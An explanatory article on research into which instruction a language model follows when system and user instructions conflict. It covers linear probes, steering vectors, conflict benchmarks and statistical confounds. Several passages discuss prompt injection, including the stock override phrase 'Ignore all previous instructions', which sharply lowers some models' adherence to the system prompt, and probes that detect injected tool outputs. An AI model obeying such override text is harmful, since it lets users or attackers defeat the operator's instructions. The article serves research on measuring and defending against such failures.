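# Finding where a language model decides whose instruction to follow: probes, steering vectors and what they prove

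## What does it mean for a model to decide whose instruction to follow?

A chatbot that runs on a large language model usually takes instructions from more than one party. The company behind the product writes a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation that users normally don't see, and the user then types requests. If the model can search the web or open files, the text it retrieves may also contain instructions. These instructions usually fit together, but they can conflict. For example, a system prompt might require every answer to be valid JSON, a data format that programs use to exchange information, because the company's software has to read the answers. If a user then asks for an explanation of photosynthesis in plain prose, the model must either ignore the user's choice of format or return an answer the software cannot read.

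A prompt like this, in which two sources give instructions that no response can obey together, is called a conflict trial. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 41 pairs of conflicting instructions, such as writing in JSON versus plain prose, each with a small program that checks which instruction the response obeyed. Researchers use conflict trials to find out what inside a model determines which instruction it follows, and they rely on two tools. A linear probe uses the model's internal activations to predict which instruction it will follow before it starts writing. A steering vector changes those activations to try to change which instruction the model follows.

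"Decide" here means only that the model processes the prompt and produces a response that obeys one source and not the other. It is an open question whether some identifiable step in that processing determines which source the model obeys, and most of the experiments bear on this question.

### How the sources reach the model

A language model receives the messages from all parties as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Special tokens called role tags mark each stretch of text as system, user, assistant, reasoning or tool text.

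In the format documented for Meta's *Llama 3.1*, the photosynthesis prompt begins with a token that marks the start of the text. Next is a header, which consists of the word "system" between two special tokens, followed by the demand for JSON and a token that ends the turn. A second header contains the word "user" and precedes the request for prose. The prompt ends with a header containing the word "assistant", after which the model begins to write. Tool output has a fourth role, called "ipython". OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use the same basic structure with different names, and a "developer" message contains what most people call the system prompt.

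The tags are therefore tokens like any others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) stress in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that system text, user text, web pages and the model's own earlier reasoning all arrive in a single stream. In a standard model of this kind, only the trained weights can make text after a system tag take priority over text after a user tag. Some models have no system tag. Balp-Straffon and colleagues point out that the chat template of Google's Gemma-3-27B has no system role and pastes the system text into the user's turn.

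Developers want training to instil the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources that Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). System messages outrank user messages, which outrank tool outputs. The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. If the system prompt sets up a car-salesman bot and the user asks for Spanish, the bot should speak Spanish. If the user tells it to sell a car for a dollar, it should ignore the order, or refuse if it can't otherwise continue. Wallace and colleagues were stricter about tool outputs and assumed that the model should ignore any instructions in them. In 2026 developers use reinforcement learning to train models to follow the ranking. For example, in *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) had one model write hostile low-priority messages and used a Python program to grade another model's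 responses.

Guo and colleagues also give the intended rule an exact form. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set that the i-th source allows, counting down from the highest rank. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set contains anything, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Each source of instructions narrows the set of allowed responses, but an instruction is ignored if it would leave no allowed response. In the photosynthesis example, the system prompt allows only JSON responses, and the user's topic narrows these to JSON about photosynthesis. The demand for prose is ignored because none of the remaining responses could satisfy it. In practice, some models break this rule and follow the user in most such trials, though measuring this fairly takes some care.

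### Layers, positions and the last prompt token

A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends it through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B, the small open-weight model used in much of this research). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading the vector and adding its own result to it. The vector at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus everything the earlier layers added. The paper calls this running sum the residual stream, and each token position has its own.

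A layer writes in two ways. Its attention heads fetch information from the residual streams of other positions, and they are the only parts that move anything between positions. Its MLP block, a small neural network, works on each position separately. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, write the result, leaving aside a rescaling step, as

h(final) = h(start) + the sum over all layers of (attention output + MLP output).

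The model then scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of h(final) and that token's vector, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The scores determine which token comes next. Researchers call all the intermediate numbers "activations", but in this field they mostly use the word for the residual stream at some layer and position.

Attention heads in these models can't draw on later tokens, so activations at the system prompt's tokens can't reflect a conflict with the user's message, which comes later. The last prompt token comes after both instructions, and the model computes the first token of its response from the residual stream there, so most probes read activations at that position. In Llama's format, this token is part of the template that ends every prompt (the assistant header and the spacing after it). Because the token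 is the same in every trial, any difference in its activations between two otherwise similar prompts came from earlier text through the attention heads.

With gpt-oss, the last prompt token is further from the answer because the model first writes a token that names an output channel, and then usually some reasoning, before the user-facing text.

### Reading and pushing along a direction

A linear probe is about the simplest classifier there is. Alain and Bengio introduced it for neural networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). For a choice between two outcomes it computes

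p = sigmoid(w·h + b),

where h is the activation vector at one layer and position, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and the sigmoid squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Here p is the estimated probability that the system instruction will win.

To get w and b, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand conflict trials and stores h at the last prompt token. The model then writes its response, a checking program labels the trial "followed system" or "followed user", and a standard fitting procedure finds the w and b that best predict the labels. The researcher then tests w and b on trials that were not used in the fitting. None of this changes the language model. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) adds a third label for responses that obey neither side, such as a mixture of two languages when each instruction required a single language.

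The vector w, scaled to length 1, is a direction in the space of activations. An activation's projection is its dot product with this direction, and it measures how far the activation lies along it. In the convention of Balp-Straffon and colleagues, a positive projection means the activation lies towards the system's side.

Steering uses a direction the other way round. While the model runs, a piece of added code replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

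h' = h + αv,

where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. The direction may come from a probe, but it need not. Zeng took the average activation on one kind of conflict prompt and subtracted the average on another.

As a two-dimensional example, let v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and h = (1, −2). The projection of h onto v is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.0, on the user's side. A probe with w = v and b = 0 gives the system a probability of about 0.27. Steering with α = 3 adds (1.8, 2.4), so the new activation is (2.8, 0.4) and its projection is 1.68 + 0.32 = 2.0, on the system's side. The same probe now gives the system a probability of about 0.88.

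The projection rose by 3, which is exactly α. When v has length 1, steering always raises the projection by α, in any model and for any direction, even a random one. A changed probe reading after steering is therefore not a finding, but a changed response would be, such as JSON where the model previously wrote prose. Whether the response changes depends on how the later layers respond to this direction, which the calculation above doesn't include.

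A model's layers read the residual stream through linear maps, so a layer could in principle pick up whatever a linear probe can. This is a reason to hope that linear probes find features the model uses. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports a common belief that they do, and that more complex probes risk inferring features the model doesn't use. The review also warns that some of the field's assumptions are better supported than others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, similarly urges caution in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

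### Source, conflict, winner and output format

Suppose a probe works well on the photosynthesis prompt and its relatives. What has it found? There are at least four candidates.

The model might represent the source of a piece of text, in this case that the demand for JSON came from the system prompt. It might represent that the two demands conflict. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) treats finding the relevant instructions and working out which of them still apply as separate stages, so a model could identify both demands and still rank them wrongly. It might represent that the response will follow the user's demand. Or it might represent only the format of the coming answer, in this case prose, and not who asked for it.

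Source is a property of a piece of text, and conflict is a property of the whole prompt. Winner and format are properties of the response, which doesn't exist yet when the probe is applied. In a carelessly built set of prompts, these four properties are correlated, and a probe trained on those prompts will pick up whichever is easiest to decode.

Winner and format are the pair most likely to cause trouble. A JSON answer nearly always opens with a bracket and a prose answer with a word, and the model computes that first token at the very place where the probe reads. The late layers there have to carry something about format. To pull the two apart, researchers add the swapped assignment, the same conflict with the instructions exchanged between the sources:

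| System demands | User demands | Response | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | prose | JSON | system |
| JSON | prose | prose | user |
| prose | JSON | prose | system |
| prose | JSON | JSON | user |

If the prompts cover only the upper two rows, the system wins exactly when the model is about to write JSON, so the probe's accuracy can't show which of the two it detects. If all four rows appear equally often, the format alone doesn't predict the winner. Even a linear probe given both the format and the assignment would get at most three rows right, because the winner depends on how the two combine and a linear probe can only add them up.

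Real models don't fill the four rows equally, though, which is another reason a probe's score can mislead. If a model obeys demands for JSON whichever slot they are in, then knowing which instruction is in which slot is enough to guess the winner. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested for this with a classifier that was given each trial's instruction pair, phrasing and assignment, but no activations. It predicted the winner well above chance. The problem is worse in *One Skill Takes Over* (2026), which studies prompts containing two conflicting "skills" (instruction files for an AI agent). Among outputs in which one skill takes over, guessing the usual winner for each pair in a given order is right 96 to 99% of the time, so a probe trained on those ordered pairs could score as well just by recognising them.

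A probe meant to predict which instruction the model follows could instead learn to detect whether the instructions conflict. Models nearly always follow the system prompt when nothing conflicts with it. If a researcher mixes ordinary prompts with conflict trials and labels each one by whether the model followed the system prompt, a probe that only detects conflict would score well on the mixture but fail on conflict trials alone.

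A probe for source may pick up cues other than the role tag. In ordinary conversations, style varies with the tag, since user text tends to look like questions and reasoning text sounds like analysis. Ye and colleagues therefore wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags, so that only the tag differed between classes. Position is another cue. The system message normally comes first, so a probe for "system" may be detecting that a text is near the beginning. Position and role also affect the models differently. In the tool and file-write tasks of *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a policy that opened the conversation won less often as a system message than as a labelled user message with the same text.

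Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only the layer and token position at which the winning instruction can be read. To explain the mechanism, we would also need to know which parts of the model compute the winner from the two instructions, and which later parts use the result to write the response. Zeng similarly says that probing localises the signal without showing how the two instructions compete.

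## How can one measure which instruction wins?

Zeng and Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained their probes on labels from the model's responses. Any flaw in such labels carries over to the probe, so it matters how researchers build the trials and score the responses.

### Building a conflict trial

A conflict trial is informative only if the model can follow each instruction on its own. Otherwise, a model that doesn't write French when told to might be unable to write French, rather than giving priority to the other instruction.

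Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, started from 100 everyday writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan. They added six pairs of opposing constraints:

- English or French
- all capitals or all lowercase
- at least 300 words or fewer than 50
- at least ten sentences or fewer than five
- including two given keywords or avoiding them
- using the word "like" at least five times or less than twice

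Each pair appears in both assignments, which gives 100 × 6 × 2 = 1,200 prompts.

Swapping the assignments also keeps a model's bias towards certain outputs from distorting the compliance rate. Suppose a model writes lowercase in 90% of trials regardless of the source. It would seem to obey the system prompt 90% of the time if that prompt always asked for lowercase, but only 10% of the time if it always asked for capitals. The average is 50%, which is correct for a model that ignores the source. Geng and colleagues measured these biases by putting both constraints in the user message, in both orders. All six of their models favoured lowercase over capitals, more sentences over fewer, and leaving the keywords out. The models differed on length, where Qwen-7B leaned strongly towards short answers and Llama-8B towards long ones.

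Some responses obey neither instruction, and including them in the total can change the result a lot. In *Position, Role or Label?*, gpt-oss-20b followed the operator's policy in 63% of the replies that obeyed exactly one source, but in only 35% of all usable replies, because it often asked a question instead of acting. The system compliance rate, which most of the probing work uses, includes every conflict trial in the total.

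### How often models obey the system prompt

The six models in *Control Illusion* followed a constraint 75 to 91% of the time when it was the only one. When the user contradicted the system prompt, they followed the system prompt much less often, with averages from 9.6% for Qwen-7B and 10.1% for Llama-8B to 40.8% for GPT-4o and 45.8% for GPT-4o-mini. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt raised GPT-4o's rate from 47.0 to 63.8% on the simpler prompts, but Qwen-7B's only from 10.1 to 11.8%.

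These models are about two years old, and newer ones do better on at least some tests. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations and found that mean compliance was 84.6% when a user's request conflicted with a system rule, and 69.6% when text returned by a tool conflicted with the user's request. The two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, since many system prompts in *IH-Benchmark* also tell the model to ignore attempts to override them. But a low system compliance rate is not a fixed property of language models.

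Geng and colleagues then dropped the system prompt and put both constraints in one user message. As social cues, they attributed the two constraints to a CEO and an intern, to a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or to 90% of surveyed experts and a minority. The table gives the share of responses that followed the higher-ranked constraint, counting only responses that followed exactly one.

| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
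|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

All three models followed each social cue more often than the system role. Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn social hierarchies from pretraining text, and that these hierarchies can outweigh the system and user roles, which developers add in later training.

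This comparison is weaker than it looks because only the social trials have a neutral baseline. They covered both orders of the instructions and both assignments of the cues, so a model that ignored the cues should score about 50%. By that standard, the CEO label had little effect on Qwen-7B, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the intern in about two thirds of cases. In the system trials, the system message always came first. A model that always followed the latest instruction would therefore score 0% in the system column and 50% in the other three, even if neither roles nor social cues affected it. The figures for GPT-4o-mini and for expert consensus are well above 50%, so those cues probably have an effect. Judging the system role in the same way requires knowing how the model handles the same two instructions without a system prompt.

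### The System Authority Delta

Balp-Straffon and colleagues built this comparison into their benchmark. They ran each of the 41 conflicts in four conditions:

1. One constraint is in the system prompt and the user gives only a task.
2. One constraint is in the user message and there is no system prompt.
3. The system prompt and the user message contain opposing constraints.
4. Both constraints are in the user message.

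In the third condition, the wording also varied. The system instruction had five versions, including a bare statement, a claim that the configuration is locked, and a warning that violations will be flagged. The user's instruction also had five, including a plain request, a plea, and "Ignore all previous instructions". With 25 pairings of these versions and 50 tasks, there are 41 × 2 × 25 × 50 = 102,500 conflict prompts. The other three conditions use 4,100 prompts each, for a total of 114,800 per model.

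The System Authority Delta is then

delta = (system compliance rate with plain wording) − (rate at which the first instruction wins when both are in the user message).

Suppose model X follows the system instruction in 60% of plainly worded conflict trials. When both instructions are in the user message, it follows the first one 80% of the time, so its delta is 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20. Model Y follows the system instruction in 40% of conflict trials and the first of two instructions in a user message 25% of the time, so its delta is 0.40 − 0.25 = +0.15. X follows the system instruction more often than Y, but moving the first instruction into the system prompt makes X less likely to follow it and Y more likely.

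Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight models. All of them followed single instructions at least 94% of the time, so the constraints weren't hard on their own. In conflict trials, the system compliance rate ranged from 0.10, for Llama-3.1-8B, to 0.96.

| Model | System Authority Delta | Conflict responses that mention the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 | 4.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | 0.3% |
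| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 | 34.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | 5.9% |

Gemma-3-27B's result may be due to its chat template. The template has no system role, so the conflict prompt reaches the model as one user message containing both instructions, which is nearly the same prompt as in the fourth condition. The two prompts should therefore give nearly identical rates, and a delta near zero, however the model handles the conflict. This probably doesn't fully explain Gemma-4-E2B's result, since the delta rises with size among the three Gemma-4 models.

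A model that followed the first instruction 90% of the time in both conditions would have a delta of zero, so a delta near zero doesn't mean that a model picks at random. The delta alone therefore can't support Balp-Straffon and colleagues' description of Gemma-3-27B's choice as roughly a coin flip even when the model points out the conflict. The table does show that mentioning a conflict is different from resolving it in the system's favour, since Gemma-3-27B mentions the conflict far more often than Gemma-4-31B, which has by far the largest delta.

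Wording had large effects in some models. "Ignore all previous instructions" cut the system compliance rate of both Llama models to 0.02 or less, while Gemma-4-31B's stayed high in all 25 combinations of wordings. Telling gpt-oss-20b that its system configuration was locked raised its rate by 0.27, but the same claim made almost no difference to Llama-3.1-8B. An average over all 25 combinations therefore depends partly on which wordings the researchers chose. The delta avoids this problem by using only the plain wordings.

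### Position, role and label

The delta also has a problem, because its two conditions differ in more than the role. The instructions arrive in two messages in the conflict condition but share one in the comparison condition. *Position, Role or Label?* shows that this difference alone can change which instruction wins. The study scored about 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models. It ran most of the models with reasoning both off and on, for a total of 26 configurations.

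One of its experiments set a user's instruction against a saved memory note, with both in the user role. Among replies that followed either one, whichever came first won in 72 to 95% when the two shared a message, depending on the configuration, but in only 23 to 63% when each had its own message.

For Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, the two figures were 87% and 34%. Subtracting them as if they were the two halves of a delta gives 0.34 − 0.87 = −0.53, which would look like strong evidence that the model discounts system prompts even though neither instruction was in one. The negative deltas of the two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B could therefore come partly from splitting the instructions into two messages. The study didn't include those three models, so the size of this effect in them is unknown. In gpt-oss-20b, which it did include, the split lowered the first instruction's share from 76% to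 53%, so that model's delta of +0.20 may well understate how much the system role helps.

Even when the constraints are swapped, the system prompt still comes first in every trial, so a "followed system" label could equally mean "followed the first message".

To separate the effects of role and position, the study sent the same policy text in four ways. The text was either a real system message or an ordinary user message, placed before or after the opposing instruction. Every version carried a written label, such as "Operator policy for this deployment." For gpt-oss, a developer message took the place of the system message. The table shows how often the policy won among replies that followed one of the two sources.

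| Model | Real role, first | Label only, first | Real role, last | Label only, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 10% | 37% | 33% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75% | 68% | 88% | 54% |

In Qwen3-8B, the policy did better when it came last, and better as labelled user text than in the system role. A benchmark that always puts the policy first and in the system role would record the 10% without showing whether position or role was responsible. In gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI trained to rank system and developer messages above user messages, using the real role instead of labelled user text helped in both positions, and by 33 points when the policy came last.

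The effect of the real role also depends on the type of task. In tool and file-write tasks, the policy did worse in the real role in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 points when the policy came first. In output-format tasks, no configuration showed a clear drop, and both gpt-oss models gained 11 to 14 points from the real role. In Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, the real role lowered the policy's score by 31 points in tool and file tasks but only about one point in format tasks.

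This may be because these models' chat templates put the tool definitions in the system or developer turn, so a policy in the real role sits next to them, whereas the labelled version comes after them. The experiment can't separate this from an effect of the role itself. Most conflicts researchers use for probing concern format, wording or style, so the large penalty in tool tasks may not apply to them. The effect of splitting instructions across messages is a more serious worry for those conflicts.

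### Errors in the checkers

These rates also depend on the programs that score the responses. A checker that searches for a forbidden word will wrongly report a violation when the model explains that it is avoiding the word "however". Checkers can also mis-score a response that puts several lines of formatted text before valid JSON, or one that refuses part of the request and carries out the rest.

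Some constraints are a matter of degree, such as how much of a text is in capitals. For these, the checker computes a score and compares it with a threshold. Balp-Straffon and colleagues chose the thresholds separately for each model and conflict, looking for values that sorted the single-instruction responses correctly and didn't split a cluster of scores from the conflict trials.

Checking responses only with code also limits which conflicts researchers can study. *Control Illusion* left out safety rules and tone because they would need much more complex scoring. McCauley and colleagues cover more types of instructions, including limits on topics and on what the model may disclose, but they use other language models as judges where code isn't enough. In those cases, the label depends on a second model's assessment of the response.

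A few labeling errors can matter when one outcome is rare. Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the system in about 10% of conflict trials, and 6.9% of its responses contained a refusal. If a checker counted refusals as obeying the system, refusals could make up a large part of the "followed system" class, and a probe trained on those labels would partly learn to predict refusals.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues looked for such errors by comparing samples of responses with their labels, concentrating on responses close to a threshold, refusals, and responses that mentioned the conflict. They revised 19 of the 41 checkers in three rounds. Their final audit found no severe problems, although the checker for verb tense still accepted some future-tense text as present tense when they steered the model.

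## Can a probe predict which instruction will win?

In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe can predict with high accuracy which instruction will win a conflict trial before the model writes anything. This accuracy alone doesn't show that the probe has found a representation of the choice, because a classifier given only a description of the prompt, without the model's activations, can also predict much of the outcome. The probe's accuracy therefore has to be judged against that classifier's.

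### Early results on Llama-3.1-8B

Zeng expanded the set of prompts in *Control Illusion* to 120,000. They cover every kind of constraint in that benchmark except capitals against lowercase, with 30 variations of each. The conflicts are framed either as system against user or with one of the three social cues described above.

Zeng labelled each response as obeying the higher-ranked constraint, the lower-ranked one or neither, so each probe had three classes, with one weight vector per class. At the last prompt token, each layer had one probe on the output of the attention heads, one on the output of the MLP block and one on the residual stream after both.

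The score for these probes is the AUC, or area under the ROC curve. With two classes, it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive trial gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose the system instruction won in three trials, the positives, with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the user instruction won in two, with scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The positive trial has the higher score in five of the six positive-negative pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

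The AUC exceeded 0.89 in all four framings. It rose steeply through the early layers, flattened near layer 10 of 32, and later fell slightly. Zeng concludes that the model quickly forms a representation of its decision, earlier and more strongly for system-user conflicts than for social ones.

An AUC of 0.89 is less impressive here than it sounds, because a classifier can get a high AUC just by favoring the most common class. Zeng used a "micro-averaged" AUC, which turns each trial into three yes-or-no questions, one per class, and pools the answers. If 80% of responses obey the user, 10% the system and 10% neither, a classifier that ignores the activations and gives every trial the scores 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has an AUC of 0.85. If the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, giving every trial the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 yields an AUC of 0.75.

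Zeng doesn't report the share of trials in each class, but Llama-8B obeyed the system in only about 10% of the trials in *Control Illusion*, so the more lopsided split is realistic for system-user conflicts. Lopsided classes could also explain why the system-user probes scored higher than the social ones. Zeng reports no probe trained on shuffled labels or on features of the prompt, either of which would have helped settle this.

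Class shares are the same at every layer, so they can't explain the rise with depth. Some rise was inevitable, though, because the last prompt token is the same in every trial and information about the rest of the prompt reaches it only layer by layer. The curve shows that information related to the outcome is present at that token by about layer 10, but this could be as simple as which constraints the prompt contains and where they are.

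Zeng also compared the weight vectors of probes from different framings by their cosine similarity, which is their dot product after scaling each to length 1. At layer 12, the three social probes resembled one another, while the system-user probe's similarity to all three was near zero or slightly negative. Zeng takes this as evidence that the model represents the two types of conflict in distinct subspaces.

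The system-user and social probes seem to have little in common, since their similarity is near zero, as it would be for two random directions in Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional activation space. The prompt layout may explain this, because the social framings put both constraints in one message and the system-user framing splits them. But probes for the same outcome on the same trials can also have low similarity, as the three probes of Balp-Straffon and colleagues were nearly perpendicular. A more direct test would apply a probe from one framing to trials from another and see whether it still predicts which instruction wins.

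### Three ways to fit the probe

Balp-Straffon and colleagues kept only responses that obeyed exactly one side, and balanced the two classes by dropping trials from the larger one. They then fitted three kinds of linear probe to Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last prompt token.

The simplest is the difference of means. It takes the average activation over trials the system won, subtracts the average over trials the user won, and classifies a new trial by which side of the midpoint it falls on. The second method corrects this direction for the spread within each class:

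direction = Σ⁻¹(μ(system) − μ(user)),

where each μ is a class average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary within a class and which dimensions vary together. The third is ordinary logistic regression.

The correction can make a probe much more accurate. Suppose the class averages differ by 2 on one coordinate and by 1 on another, and within each class the first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the second has a variance of 0.25. The difference of means is (2, 1), which relies mostly on the noisy first coordinate and classifies about 55% of trials correctly if the data are bell-shaped. Dividing each entry by its variance gives (0.02, 4), which relies almost entirely on the second coordinate and classifies about 84% correctly.

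| Classifier, Llama-3.1-8B | Best layer | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 14 | 0.81 |
| Covariance-corrected means | 26 | 0.97 |
| Logistic regression | 20 | 0.92 |
| Prompt metadata, no activations | – | 0.80 |
| Probe on shuffled labels | – | 0.494 to 0.498 |

The shuffled-label result rules out the possibility that the probes were scored on the same trials they were trained on. For logistic regression, Balp-Straffon and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation on 5,000 trials, training each fit on 4,000 and testing it on the other 1,000. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can almost always fit 4,000 trials perfectly, whatever their labels, so accuracy on the training trials would mean nothing. The paper mentions cross-validation only for logistic regression. But if the other probes had been scored on their training trials, they should have reached high accuracy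 with shuffled labels as well as real ones, and with shuffled labels they performed at chance.

A shuffled baseline is easy to beat, though, because shuffling breaks every link between a prompt and its winner, including the tendency for the system to win some kinds of conflict and the user to win others. Balp-Straffon and colleagues point out that a model that produces both outcomes must encode the difference somewhere, so high accuracy is to be expected, and they compare their probes with the metadata baseline instead.

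### How much the prompt alone can predict

The metadata baseline is a logistic regression with 52 inputs: one for each of the 41 conflicts, one for each of the ten ways of wording the system and user instructions, and one for the assignment. The best probe beats it by 17 points on Llama-3.1-8B. Balp-Straffon and colleagues report similar gaps for two other models.

| Model | Covariance-corrected probe | Difference of means | Metadata baseline |
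|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.951 | 0.74 | 0.750 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.930 | 0.77 | 0.770 |

The difference of means is at most one point better than the metadata in each of them. The case for a signal beyond the prompt's description therefore depends on the other two methods.

The replications are also weaker evidence of prediction than the Llama result. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy of 0.951 comes from the last generated token, when the whole response is already in the context, so the probe may only be detecting whether the model wrote JSON or prose. The figure for gpt-oss-20b comes from the first generated token, which is less of a problem because that model's answer normally starts later. For both models, the paper also shows the two outcomes separating at the last prompt token, but the headline accuracies were measured at the later positions.

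*ARGUS* (2025), which studies attacks on models that also take images, has a more extreme version of this problem. Its training data consist of the same prompt followed by the answer to either the user's request or the attacker's, and the probe reads the last token. The probe can learn to tell the two finished answers apart without learning anything about how the model arrives at one.

The 17-point gap on Llama-3.1-8B has a different weakness, which follows from the published design of the baseline. Balp-Straffon and colleagues don't report a test of it. As they describe it, the baseline's score is a sum:

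score = constant + conflict + system wording + user wording + assignment.

A sum like this can represent the system prompt's tendency to win the JSON conflict. But the effect of the assignment has to be the same in every conflict, so the baseline can't represent a model that always prefers prose to JSON, where the system prompt wins this conflict only when it contains the prose instruction.

Take an invented model that always writes prose instead of JSON, and always writes bulleted lists instead of numbered ones, whoever asks:

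| System demands | User demands | Response | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | prose | prose | user |
| prose | JSON | prose | system |
| bullets | numbers | bullets | system |
| numbers | bullets | bullets | user |

Let the assignment input be 1 in the first and third rows and 0 in the others. Leaving out the wordings, the four scores are c + J + a, c + J, c + L + a and c + L, where c is the constant, J and L are the weights of the two conflicts, and a is the weight of the assignment. The two scores in the rows the system wins add up to 2c + J + L + a, and so do the two in the rows the user wins. To get every row right, the first sum would have to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible because they are equal.

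If the four rows are equally common, logistic regression minimizes its loss by giving every row a probability of 0.5, so its accuracy is 50%. Weights set by hand could classify three rows correctly, but the penalty for the confident mistake on the fourth would outweigh the gain. A baseline with one input for each combination of conflict and assignment would classify all four correctly, still without using activations.

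The benchmark has only 82 combinations of conflict and assignment. Unlike the baseline, a linear probe with thousands of weights can learn a separate answer for each combination if the activations reveal which one a prompt belongs to. Some, or in principle all, of the 17 points could therefore reflect the model's preferences for certain outputs.

The real effect must be smaller than in the example. The baseline already reaches 0.80, so interactions can add at most 20 points. Llama-3.1-8B also follows the user in most trials, which leaves less room for a fixed preference to decide the winner. But the preferences that Geng and colleagues measured show that the problem isn't hypothetical, and it could be checked without new experiments. The benchmark has 50 tasks for every combination of conflict, assignment and wordings. A much stronger baseline would predict the usual winner for each combination,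 estimated on some tasks and tested on others.

### Matched pairs

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) describes a test on which this kind of baseline can't score above 50%. The test uses pairs of inputs that match in all the information available to the baseline but have different correct answers. The baseline has to give both inputs the same answer, so it gets at most one of them right.

Conflict trials could be paired so that both prompts have the same conflict, assignment and wording but different tasks and different winners. A classifier given only this metadata could not beat 50% on such pairs, even with interaction terms. A probe that did would be using information about the individual prompt. That information would still come from the prompt, since the prompt determines the activations at its last token, but it would go beyond what the model usually does.

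Sion's experiments show how much these controls can change a result. Sion tried to read from a model's activations which path it had *not* chosen in a small symbolic environment. The first probe scored 0.020 on a paired measure of accuracy, while a baseline given only the text and the model's choice scored 0.195. In a follow-up, Sion found that identifying the chosen path could be enough to infer the other by elimination. With matched pairs that prevented this, accuracy was 0.521, statistically indistinguishable from chance.

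Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a large effect of the same kind in six models. Their probes detect whether a tool output contains an injection (an instruction hidden by an attacker), not whether the model will follow it. In the usual test, a classifier given only seven numbers about position and text length reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98. When they compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection, the classifier's AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75.

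On applications it had seen in training, the standard probe's median AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.87, and at its default threshold it raised a false alarm on 80% of the clean twins. It had learned something about injections, but much of its apparent skill came from recognizing the setting. After Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins and harmless look-alikes to the training data, false alarms on the twins fell to 17% and the AUC against them rose to 0.98.

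### Control tasks

The worry that a probe might learn its labels in some uninteresting way is older than this line of research. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, in which a probe of the same kind has to learn random labels. Barez and colleagues give the resulting measure as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

If selectivity is low, the probe's accuracy may come from its own capacity to learn labels and not from the property of interest.

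Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every occurrence of a word the same random label, so a powerful probe could succeed by memorising words. The shuffled-label control of Balp-Straffon and colleagues gives each trial its own random label, so there is nothing to memorise. A control closer to Hewitt and Liang's would draw a random winner for each of the 82 combinations of conflict and assignment, and keep it fixed across training and test trials. If a probe learned these arbitrary winners nearly as well as the real ones, its accuracy would be weak evidence about how the model chooses.

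Recent work increasingly uses controls that preserve some of the structure in the data. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses sequences with a label at every position and swaps whole series of labels between sequences, so position still partly predicts the label. On a bracket-matching task, the control probes scored about 0.24, the score expected from position alone, while the real probes scored 1.000. *Excess Separability* (2026), which covers detecting whether a model has trained on a benchmark, requires two controls: one with random labels and one with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences. By that standard, the metadata baseline for conflict trials should include interactions between metadata variables.

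### Reading the first words of the answer

Even a probe that beat every baseline built from the prompt might only be detecting the words the model is about to write. The risk is greatest in the late layers, and the best probe on Llama-3.1-8B reads layer 26 of 32.

In many of the 41 conflicts, the first word or two of the response reveal which format the model is following. One conflict sets "Hello" against "Greetings" as the opening word, and others set English against Chinese or JSON against plain English. If the activations encode both the coming word and which instruction asked for which format, they contain enough information to identify the winner. A probe that uses this information predicts the response correctly, but it detects a choice the model has already made.

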